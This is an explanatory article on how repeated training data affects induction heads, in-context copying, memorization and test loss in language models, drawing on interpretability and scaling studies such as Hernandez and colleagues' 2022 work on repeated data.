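# Repeated training data and its effect on induction heads and copying in language models

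## Language model training, copying and induction heads

Repeated training data is text that appears more than once in the text used to train a language model. Large text collections contain many copies of the same passages, and filters miss some of them. Developers also sometimes deliberately train a model on their best sources several times. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that repeating a small part of the text many times can harm a model's performance far more than that part's share of the data would suggest, and that it harms copying from context most.

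### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For example, "Mr" is a single token, while a rarer name such as "Dursley" is typically split into "D", "urs" and "ley". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its behaviour is determined by millions or billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

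The measure of error is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Guessing uniformly among 65,536 tokens, a typical vocabulary size, gives a loss of about 11.1 nats per token, and giving the right token a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Reducing the average loss by 0.4 nats multiplies the right token's probability by about 1.5, as a geometric average.

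Loss on the training text can be misleading because the model may have memorized that text. Researchers therefore keep some text out of training and report the test loss, which is the average loss on that text. An epoch is one full pass through a body of text. Different parts of a training set can have different epoch counts. For example, a model may train on most of its data once and on a small portion a hundred times.

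Test loss falls in a remarkably regular way as models grow. A scaling law describes this, in its simplest form, as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = aN^{-\alpha}, \qquad \ln L = \ln a - \alpha \ln N$$

People draw scaling laws on logarithmic axes because the curve becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, as the second form shows. If a model's loss is above this line, something has gone wrong in training, and the point on the line with the same loss gives the size of the properly trained model that would have matched it. Hernandez and colleagues use this comparison to express the damage from repetition.

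### Attention heads and skip-trigrams

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Most layers contain both an MLP, a small conventional neural network that works on each position separately, and attention heads, the only components that move information from one position to another.

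For a position $i$ with vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$, and for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ a key $W_K x_j$. The dot products of the query with the keys, rescaled so that they add up to one, give the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then adds to position $i$

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

In the formula, the query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from there. Much of the analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds on this separation. One pair of matrices can work well while the other does something unexpected.

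Elhage and colleagues began with very small transformers that had attention heads and no MLP layers. With a single layer, they could read the weights roughly as a table of skip-trigrams, which are three-token patterns in which the first token appears anywhere earlier in the text, the second is the current token and the third is the prediction. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the probability of "mind". The same head may also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … at". But because one set of matrices determines where the head attends and another determines what it outputs, the head cannot store the two phrases separately, so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

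Much of this table is copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads counted as copying heads by a test on their weights. Some heads can copy names that are tokenized differently depending on whether a space precedes them. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is one token, while "Ralph" without it is split into "R" and "alph". These heads respond to a bare "R" by attending to an earlier " Ralph" and predicting "alph". This copying is useful but crude, because a one-layer head promotes an earlier token only if the statistics of the training data make it a plausible successor to the current one. The head has no access to what came before that earlier token in the current text, so it can't complete an invented name whose pieces never followed one another in training.

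### The induction circuit

With two attention layers a much better method becomes available, and training reliably finds it. Suppose that the text contains "Mr Dursley", goes on for a few sentences and then reaches "Mr D". In tokens that is

Mr · D · urs · ley · … · Mr · D

and the right continuation is "urs". Two heads in different layers produce it together.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current position. The first "urs" now carries a mark to the effect that its predecessor was "D".
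2. In the later layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token, the second "D", and its keys from the marks. The query for "D" matches the key at the first "urs", because the mark there is "D". So the head attends to "urs", the token after the earlier "D", and not to the earlier "D" itself.
3. The value and output half of the induction head copies the attended token. It raises the logit of "urs", the score that the model converts into a probability.

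After "urs", the same steps produce "ley", and so on, so a circuit that matches a single token can reproduce a whole passage. The circuit also works regardless of which tokens are involved. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model the same random sequence of tokens three times in a row, and its induction heads still attended to the right places even though the text was unlike anything in the training data.

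Induction heads need two layers because a head's attention weights depend on the contents of the current position and the attended position. A head can match on the token before the attended one only if an earlier component has already written that token into the attended position. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) demonstrates this dependence. Removing both previous-token heads from a language model lowered the score of one of its induction heads from 0.70 to 0.01.

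The textbook account is a simplification. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the main study of these heads in larger models, includes a comment by Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, exact matches on one token recovered only about 65%, and matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. Real induction heads therefore use more context than the "D" alone. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a second way to get the same result, in which the earlier head passes along the position of the previous "D" and the induction head attends to the position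 after it.

Induction heads can also make a model's predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and a model predicts "Potter" there worse after it forms induction heads than it did before.

### The prefix-matching score

Finding induction heads in a model with hundreds of heads calls for a number that anyone can compute. Random tokens make the best test, since on them no knowledge of English can help. Take $s$ random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_s$ and show the model the sequence followed by a second copy that lacks only the last token. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the score of a head as

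$$\text{PrefixMatching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A$ holds the head's attention weights. Position $s+i$ is the second occurrence of $r_i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed its first occurrence. With $s=4$, for example, the score averages the attention from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. With $s=25$, a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far scores about 0.03.

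Olsson and colleagues used a variant with 25 random tokens shown four times. (Their printed definition describes the attended token as "followed by" the current one, which is the wrong way round: the attended token is the one that an earlier copy of the current token precedes.)

The prefix matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues computed a separate copying score, from −1 to 1, for how much a head raises the logit of the token it attends to relative to other tokens. They require an induction head to have both properties, but a head can be much stronger in one than the other. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which helped with translation between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They guess that later layers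 still have to process this head's output. A fall in prefix matching is therefore evidence about the attending half of the circuit, and any accompanying loss of copying has to be measured separately.

A test on exact tokens also misses looser matching. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found induction heads throughout the layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and the later ones matched more by meaning or sound than by token. On a poem, one of these heads attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copied the line break just as a literal induction head would.

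### When induction heads form, and what they do for a model

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters. A token late in a text is usually easier to predict than an early one because the model has more context. Using earlier text this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, whatever the size of the model. In the same period, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared and the loss curve showed a visible bump. For the large models, this was perhaps one or two percent of the way through training. The one-layer models showed none of these changes. None of the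 34 models was trained on the same data twice, so they are a reasonable guide to how the heads develop without deliberate repetition.

The timing is striking, but it shows only a correlation. Some other change, such as a general ability to make heads in different layers work together, could have produced both the induction heads and the better predictions. The large models also had only about 15 snapshots over the whole of training, so their timing is known only roughly.

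In one further experiment, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. In a second experiment, they removed attention heads one at a time from small models, both fully and partly trained, for more than 50,000 removals in total. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also clearly harmed in-context learning, but it is harder to tell how much of it the heads account for because the MLP layers can depend on several heads at once.

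Olsson and colleagues did not test the effect of removing heads from the full-scale models. By their own grading, the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is strong and causal for small attention-only models, causal but weaker for small models with MLP layers, and correlational for large models. Later experiments, including those of Şahin and colleagues, have weakened this broad claim. The narrower claim, that induction heads copy sequences that recur in the context, is much safer, if only because Olsson and colleagues define the heads by their copying of repeated random tokens. The finding that the heads form early in training has also held up. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) takes it as established that they do so in any model with several heads and at least two layers, but treats the exact moment, and the reason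 for it, as unexplained.

### Memorization, double descent and deduplication

An induction head applies a general rule that works for any text, whereas memorization stores particular training text in the model's weights so that the model can predict that text without a general rule. A model that has memorized the first page of Harry Potter can continue "Mr D" with "urs" even if the name has not yet appeared in the prompt. A model with good induction heads can complete a newly invented name, provided that the name has already appeared once in the prompt. Both can make the same predictions on a familiar passage, which is one reason for testing with random tokens.

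Double descent is a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. It has been found in many neural networks, and can appear as the model grows, as the amount of data changes or as training continues within a single run. Statisticians used to expect error to keep rising once a model had too much capacity for its data, because the model would start to fit accidents of the training set.

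Deduplication is the removal of exact or near copies from a training corpus, normally before training. Exact copies of a whole document are easy to find, but near copies, such as the same article under two page headers, are harder. Hernandez and colleagues note that imperfect filters miss repeated sentences, paragraphs and entire documents.

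## Repetition within a text and repetition across training

Deduplication aims to leave one copy of everything, but a language model needs some repetition in its training text to learn to copy. Whether repetition helps or harms depends largely on whether the copies appear within one stretch of text that the model reads at once or at separate points in training.

### Kinds of repetition

Within-context repetition occurs when a word or passage recurs inside one context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. Across-training repetition occurs when the same text appears at several separate points in training, perhaps billions of tokens apart. These two kinds of repetition let the model lower its loss in different ways. If an earlier copy is still in the window, an attention head can find it and copy the token that followed it. If the earlier copy appeared thousands of updates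 ago, only the resulting changes to the weights remain, so the model has to predict the text from memory or from general rules.

A developer can repeat the whole corpus or only part of it. Two epochs over everything give every document a repeat count $R$ of 2. Hernandez and colleagues instead showed most documents once and a small set, the repeated pool, many times. If the pool contains $u$ tokens and the whole training run $D$ tokens, the repeated fraction is

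$$f = \frac{R\,u}{D}.$$

A pool of 0.1% of $D$ shown 100 times and a pool of 1% shown ten times both give an $f$ of 10%, but the second pool holds ten times as much text to memorize. Researchers studying repetition therefore have to report both $R$ and $f$.

Copies also differ in how close they are, and can be exact, near or semantic. Semantic copies have the same content in different words or another language, so they may share hardly any tokens, and a filter that matches strings cannot detect a translation.

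Real text often falls under several of these headings. For example, the same licence header might open a million source-code files. Each file contains it once, so this is across-training repetition with an $R$ of a million. A filter that compares whole files misses it because the rest of each file is different. If the header is 200 tokens long, it supplies 200 million tokens of training text, but the model can memorize it easily because it has only 200 tokens to store.

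By contrast, a page of XML, a format that labels each piece of data with tags, may repeat the same tags a hundred times but exist only once on the web. Its repeat count is 1, so a deduplication filter keeps it, but nearly every line gives the model practice in copying from its context.

When thousands of different news articles print the same quotation, the repeated unit is a sentence. An article seldom prints the quotation twice, so the model usually has to recall it from its weights. Some articles shorten the quotation, which creates near copies, and foreign newspapers translate it, which creates semantic copies. Some of this repetition can be useful, since people may want a model to know a famous line.

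The hardest case to classify is two copies of a document in one context. Developers usually join documents end to end to fill windows of a fixed length, so a document and its copy can end up in the same window. $R$ is 2, and a deduplication filter would delete one of the copies. But the model can attend to the earlier copy while it predicts the later one, so an induction head can get almost every token right, which leaves little to gain from memorizing. Some developers block attention between documents that share a window. The model then cannot attend to the earlier copy, so the pair counts as repetition across training.

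### Burstiness and in-context learning

The idea that repetition within a context teaches a model to use that context comes largely from an experiment on images. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) observed that natural text is bursty, meaning that a rare name is absent from most documents and then appears many times in one. To vary burstiness, they used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth for the transformer to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label. Another character also appeared three times, so that the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters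 were drawn at random.

Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could get a bursty sequence right either by memorizing the label or by looking it up a few positions earlier. Separate tests showed which method it had learned. One test used two characters from outside the training set and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the model could find the right label only from the context. The other used a character from the training set that did not appear earlier in the sequence, which meant the model had to rely on its weights.

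The more bursty sequences the training data contained, and so the more repetition within the context, the better the models became at reading labels from the context and the worse they became at recalling them. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Enough repetition across training could shift models back towards recalling labels. Some models began by using the context but drifted towards memorized labels as the same characters kept recurring.

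The trade-off can be avoided. In Chan and colleagues' first experiments, every character was equally common, and no model was good at both memorizing characters and reading unfamiliar ones from context. They then made each character's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common character appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Natural languages have roughly this distribution. The resulting model memorized the ten most common characters and still read unfamiliar ones from context. With a steeper skew, in-context learning faded.

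Labelling characters is very different from predicting text. Chan and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from their results what attention heads the models had formed.

### How repetition speeds up a copying circuit

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of repetition on associative recall, a task that transformers typically solve with an induction head. The model reads a list of key–value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to give that key's value. After "A K, Z Y, B M, Z", the right answer is "Y". During training, accuracy stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

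To explain the long plateau, they analysed a simpler model that has to find one relevant token among $T$ and learn how to transform it into the answer. At first the model spreads its attention evenly. The relevant token gets a weight of only $1/T$, so the transformation receives a faint training signal. And as long as the transformation is wrong, attending to the right token hardly reduces the error, so attention receives almost no signal either. Each part improves only as the other does, which makes progress slow at first and then very fast. If tokens have $d$ dimensions and the relevant token appears $B$ times in the context, the length of the plateau grows as

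$$t_{\text{plateau}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{d}\;T}{B}.$$

Simulations of the simple model agreed closely, with fitted exponents of 0.49 for $d$, 0.99 for $T$ and −0.99 for $B$. Showing the relevant token twice halves the wait because attention is evenly spread at first, so twice as much of it falls on that token.

Repetition across examples helps in a less obvious way. Suppose that in a share $p$ of the examples the relevant token is always the same one. The plateau then scales as

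$$t_{\text{plateau}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{d}\;T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d=64$ and $p=1/4$, this is a little under half the length without repetition. The model quickly learns how to transform the familiar token, which helps its attention settle on the right position. Once it attends there, it also learns more quickly how to transform unfamiliar tokens.

When Zucchet and colleagues moved to full transformers and associative recall, the exponents changed but the overall pattern stayed the same. Doubling the number of pairs in the list made the models take nearly five times as long to acquire the ability. They suggest that the effect is so steep because two attention layers have to learn jointly where to attend. Repeating the key within the list sped up learning by a factor of about 4, while making two particular tokens more common as queries across the training set sped it up by a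 factor of about 2. Both figures were measured on test lists without repetition, so the models had learned something general.

More repetition always made the training loss fall sooner, but beyond some point the models learned shortcuts. If the queried key tends to appear several times in a list, a model can do well by answering with the most common value, but this doesn't help when every pair appears once. In the most repetitive runs, test accuracy began to rise only late in training. Repetition across training can therefore speed up the formation of a copying circuit, but too much of it can harm generalization. The speed-up may not carry over to repeated documents. Zucchet and colleagues repeated single tokens while the rest of each list varied, whereas a repeated document keeps every token the same, so the model can memorize the whole text.

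### Predicting when induction heads appear

Associative recall rewards copying in every example. Ordinary text rewards it only now and then, and researchers at Georgetown University studied how often is enough. For *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, they trained small models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size $b$, the number of sequences that the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context length $c$. Induction heads began to form after about

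$$U \approx \frac{573{,}000}{b^{0.37}\,c^{0.62}}$$

updates. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about a third but increases the number of tokens by 30%. The number of parameters made no significant difference, and the formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed token counts.

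Induction heads formed in fewer updates with longer contexts in the Georgetown experiments, whereas longer lists delayed them in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues. The Georgetown researchers point out that a longer stretch of natural text puts more tokens into each update and contains more repeated phrases, both of which help, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. A longer list of key–value pairs mainly adds that difficulty.

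The researchers also selected training text to vary the share of stretches that contained at least one repeated pair of adjacent tokens, while keeping batch size and context length fixed. With more repetition, induction heads did not begin to form significantly earlier, but they grew faster once they had begun and ended up stronger. When only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. These results qualify the speed-ups from associative recall, because repetition in ordinary text seems to affect how strong the heads become more than when they start to form. The comparison rests on only a few runs, however.

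A further experiment with 60 models separated two properties of repeated pairs. Frequency is how often a token A returns after an earlier "A B". Reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed roughly where

$$\text{reliability} > 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

B has to follow about 37% of the time if such a return makes up 10% of all tokens, and about 89% of the time if it makes up only 1%. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. This makes sense because a head that copies B is useful only if B is usually right. Repeated pairs alone were not enough. In artificial text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even when frequency and reliability were both 90%.

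### Tracing induction heads to their training text

These experiments manipulated statistics of the text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the individual pieces of training text that build an induction head. They used influence functions, which estimate how some measured quantity would change if one training sample counted slightly more. For a sample $z$ and a score $s$ for one attention head, the influence is

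$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_h s^{\top}\, H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h L(z).$$

Training on $z$ moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, $\nabla_h L(z)$. The formula compares that movement with $\nabla_h s$, the direction that raises the score, after using $H_h^{-1}$ to correct for the curvature of the loss. The subscript $h$ restricts the calculation to one head's weights. Chen and colleagues defined the score as how much the head itself raises the logit of the correct token on repeated blocks of random tokens. A large positive influence therefore means training on the sample pushes this head towards copying.

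An influence function only estimates a sample's effect, so the researchers tested its estimates by retraining. They used the four smallest models of Pythia, an open family whose training data and order are public, with 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all of the roughly one million samples from the thousand updates during which its main induction head formed, and selected the 100,000 with the most influence. They then trained the model again, either ignoring those samples or inserting an extra copy of each. The head formed later or more weakly without the samples, and sooner with the extra copies. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The other three models gave similar results.

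The most influential samples were very repetitive. Many were XML or LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical documents. One was a settings file that listed colours under the same repeated tags, with long strings of encoded data that were nearly identical from one colour to the next. Others contained code or database rows, and one was the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. A text-quality filter might well remove some of these samples, even though they were among the most useful for forming an induction head.

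Repetition does not fully explain the effect of high-influence samples. Chen and colleagues also inserted samples that had the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and were similar in subject and predictability, but had not scored highly for influence, and these helped less. High-influence samples for one induction head also helped the others in the same model, so they seem to promote copying in general.

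The extra copies repeat text across training, but only with $R = 2$, and the text itself contains a lot of repetition within the context. The experiment shows that showing the model such text once more can help the circuit, but it does not test the effect of a hundred showings.

None of the samples was essential. Models trained with and without them reached similar induction scores, and the smallest model's score rose even when training excluded 95% of all samples in the period. The most influential tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but they were spread evenly through training, and samples from earlier or later periods could replace them. Chen and colleagues conclude that evidence for copying accumulates steadily from ordinary text until the head forms, and that repetitive samples provide it in a more concentrated form.

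Samples from any period work, but when they are shown can still matter. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, gave extra weight to repeated patterns at different times in the training of a small language model. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when it was applied just as the circuit was beginning to form than when it was applied earlier.

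Chen and colleagues also tracked in-context learning, measuring it almost the same way as Olsson and colleagues. It improved when they added the influential samples and worsened when they removed them. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but allow that both could have a hidden common cause. That possibility matters because the experiment changed the training text, and text full of repetition trains every part of the model, including other components that might use the context. The experiment does establish that the same change in the data moves both measures together.

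Some evidence also suggests that stronger induction heads don't necessarily make a model more useful. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short snippets into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. In the basic version, each snippet was a series of 20 random tokens, repeated once. Each series was newly drawn, so almost all the repetition was within a context. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural samples, and this share fell steadily to zero. The snippets reliably increased the activity of induction heads. But with the same amount of computation, they brought no consistent gain on tasks where the prompt includes a few worked examples, and on one set of these tasks the largest model did best when trained without snippets.

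Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. The models trained only on natural text lost the most in-context ability. They infer that natural text makes a model depend more on a few induction heads, while the snippets spread copying over many heads that can replace one another. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, who measured how well a model predicts running text rather than how well it performs tasks. But Sabry and Belz's results mean that a head's high prefix-matching score is weak evidence that the model relies on it.

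### Why larger models treat more documents as duplicates

Two documents can be duplicates for one model and not for another. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compares documents by their gradients, which determine how training on each would change the weights. Training on two documents with nearly parallel gradients is much like training on one of them twice.

Researchers took 1,000 educational web pages and altered them by adding random typing errors, removing words, or translating them into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, the gradients of a page and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. These gradients mainly reflected superficial features, such as the page's language. The gradients of a page and its translation were more similar in more capable models and later in training. A model that represents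 the meaning of a text learns much the same thing from both versions.

Their mathematical account splits each gradient into a part that all documents share, a part that depends on meaning and a part that depends on wording. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation between documents that is due to meaning. If $n$ documents express $K$ distinct meanings, all equally common, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

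independent documents. Ten million documents with a million distinct meanings are worth about 5 million to a model with a $\rho$ of 0.1, but only about 1.7 million to a model with a $\rho$ of 0.5. The corpus is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the model.

Larger models usually train on more text, and larger collections contain more close matches. Kazdan and colleagues turned about 190 million web pages into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million pages, similarity rose slowly and predictably with sample size. Beyond ten million pages it rose much faster, even though the collection had already been deduplicated. In a collection of text written by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

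The similar gradients are good evidence that capable models learn overlapping things from semantic copies, but the evidence that this harms them is much weaker. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic copies, so they used exact copies instead. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from a limited pool. With a small pool, the smallest models did about as well as they would have on fresh text, but the larger the model, the worse it did compared with training on fresh text. A growing sensitivity to meaning cannot explain that result, because exact copies have identical gradients in every model. The larger models also trained for longer, so they saw each document more often, and they had more capacity to memorize it. A translation does not repeat the original's sequence of tokens, so a model cannot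 predict it simply by reproducing the original from memory. It is still not known whether semantic copies do the same damage as exact ones.

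## How much a small repeated fraction costs

Two studies have directly measured the damage from exact copies by repeating a small set of documents many times in otherwise unique training text. Hernandez and colleagues found that this could harm a model as much as halving its size. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with more modern training budgets and found that the repetition could waste a third of the computation. Other researchers have found that training on an entire corpus about four times does almost no harm. The findings differ mostly because the experiments varied in how often they repeated each document and how much unique text they used relative to the model's size.

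### The 2022 experiments

Hernandez and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, regardless of its size. The text came from a collection of 400 billion tokens, a little over half of it filtered web pages and about a third books. For each run, they fixed the repeated fraction $f$ and then chose the size of the repeated pool. At an $f$ of 10%, 90 billion training tokens appeared once and the other 10 billion were copies from the pool. For a given $f$, changing the pool size didn't change the amount of training or the share of copies, so any difference in test loss came from how often the text in the pool was repeated. The runs covered values of $f$ from 1% to 90%, and the largest models had about a billion parameters.

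In the best-known result, a model with 800 million parameters was trained with an $f$ of 10%, using a pool of 0.1% of the training data shown 100 times. Its test loss rose to roughly that of a model half its size trained without repetition. The smaller model's size is given as 400 million parameters in the paper's abstract and 340 million in the main text.

This way of expressing damage is called effective model size. By the scaling law $L = aN^{-\alpha}$, a damaged model with test loss $L$ has an effective size of

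$$N_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{a}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

By the researchers' rough figures, a healthy model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.14. A 10% rise in loss therefore halves the effective size, and a 1% rise reduces it by about 7%. Effective size makes small changes in loss look large, but this is fair in a sense, because a developer would have to double the model's size to recover the 0.2 nats.

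The damage was far out of proportion to the share of copies. Leaving the copies out would have meant training the model on 90 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, which would have reduced its effective size by much less than half. At an $f$ of 3%, the worst repeat count reduced effective size by at most about 15%. At 50%, the effective size of a model with 800 million parameters fell by a factor of 10, and a model with 1.5 million parameters performed like one with 30,000. At 90%, the loss reached a factor of 73.

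### Why the worst repeat count lies in the middle

Hernandez and colleagues found the greatest damage at intermediate repeat counts, where they suspect that memorizing the pool is possible but takes up much of the model's capacity. At low counts, the pool is large and the copies are almost as useful as new text. At very high counts, the pool is so small that the model can memorize it easily, and the main harm is that the copies replace new text.

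The most damaging number of repeats also depended on model size. With 1,220 repeats and an $f$ of 10%, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, the dip in performance came at a larger size, around a billion parameters. Models with 122 repeats stayed close to the straight line of a healthy scaling law up to about 100 million parameters. Beyond that, their test loss departed from the line, at about the same size that their training loss on the repeated pool fell towards zero. The damage therefore appeared around when the models became able to memorize the pool, and the researchers suggest using training loss on the repeated text as a practical warning sign.

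At an $f$ of 90%, with between 100 and 10,000 repeats, the test loss of models with 800 million parameters fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, which is double descent within a single run. At 50%, the rise became a long plateau, during which test loss hardly improved even though the model was still training on new text. Hernandez and colleagues think the same process causes the damage at 10%, where the curves look less dramatic. If they are right, the measured damage depends partly on when training stops, because a run that ends on the plateau looks worse than one that continues past it.

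Models trained on Python code with an $f$ of 50% showed a broadly similar pattern, although the results were noisier. The Python corpus was so small that the models saw even its supposedly unique part about twice during training, and code contains many unintended duplicates. Models trained on English text with very high repetition also did slightly worse on Python than expected from their loss on English.

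### The harmful band and its extrapolation

To predict which repeat counts are dangerous, Hernandez and colleagues took the counts on either side of the peak at which the damage was half its maximum, measured on a logarithmic scale. They fitted each boundary with a power law,

$$E = kN^{\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the repeat count and $N$ the number of parameters. The lower boundary has $k = 4.2\times10^{6}$ and $\alpha = -0.56$, and the upper one has $k = 5.1\times10^{7}$ and $\alpha = -0.50$. The exponents are negative, so larger models run into trouble at lower repeat counts.

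For a model with 800 million parameters, the lower boundary is

$$4.2\times10^{6} \times (8\times10^{8})^{-0.56} \approx 43$$

and the upper one is about 1,800. The 100 repeats of the best-known case fall inside this band. For 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, the same formulas give a band from about 2 to 122. Taken literally, this means that showing such a model part of its data only twice could do serious harm. Hernandez and colleagues warned that developers of large models should be careful about repeating high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books.

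The researchers did not take the extrapolation literally. It extends from models of about a billion parameters to one of 175 billion, a factor of more than a hundred. It also assumes that every model trains on 100 billion tokens, which for GPT-3's size is less than one token per parameter. Developers train large models for longer than that, and since training past the hump reduces the damage, the real effect would probably be milder. The band would also move if the amount of training text grew with the model. The fits are rough, too. Each underlying curve had only six points, and a clean trend emerged only when the researchers averaged across five repeated fractions. They left out the runs at 1% because these were too noisy. They also expected that a different training setup, especially different regularization, could shift the boundaries.

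The results have two further limits in practice. The pool was a random sample of the corpus, so repeating it brought none of the benefits that developers hope to get from repeating an unusually good source. The researchers also measured only loss, and overfitting does not always harm performance on tasks.

### Damage that survives fine-tuning

Hernandez and colleagues took models trained on English text, with some of the text repeated a number of times chosen to do the most damage, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on Python. This removed most of the damage. However, the fine-tuned model performed like one with 1.6 times fewer parameters trained on Python from scratch, so it would have done better without the English training. A model pre-trained on unique text did better than both.

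Their accounts of this experiment differ. In one place they describe the damaged model as trained on 50% repeated tokens, with a tenfold loss of effective size, and elsewhere as trained on 90%, with a 73-fold loss. Both accounts give a factor of 1.6 after fine-tuning. In either case, the effect took extreme repetition to produce.

The damaged model also lost its memorization of the repeated text after a modest amount of fine-tuning. Earlier researchers noticed that pre-trained models sometimes end up worse than models trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They regard their result as moderately strong evidence that repetition can cause it.

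### Measuring the damage in wasted computation

The fixed budget of 100 billion tokens has become the main weakness of the 2022 experiments. Shortly before their publication, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that a given amount of computation produces the best model when model size and training text grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2022 experiments used 125 tokens per parameter for a model with 800 million parameters and about 67,000 for one with 1.5 million.

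Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore scaled the token budget with model size. They trained transformers of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, modelled on Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The text came from a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. Each model received $T = 20 \cdot m \cdot N$ tokens, where the multiplier $m$ ran from 0.25 to 4, although the largest model was trained only at $m = 1$. They kept $f$ at 10% and varied the repeat count from 1 to as many as 20,000. They scattered copies of the repeated documents at random through the unique text.

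Test loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. At the worst count measured, it was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were broad, and in some cases the loss recovered only partly at very high counts. The position of the peak followed

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96},$$

which means that a model ten times larger reaches its worst point at about a ninth of the repeat count. The most damaging pool grew from about 50,000 tokens for the smallest model to 4.5 million for the largest. Training for longer or shorter barely moved the peak. The researchers also reproduced such a peak in a simple linear regression, so it may not be peculiar to transformers.

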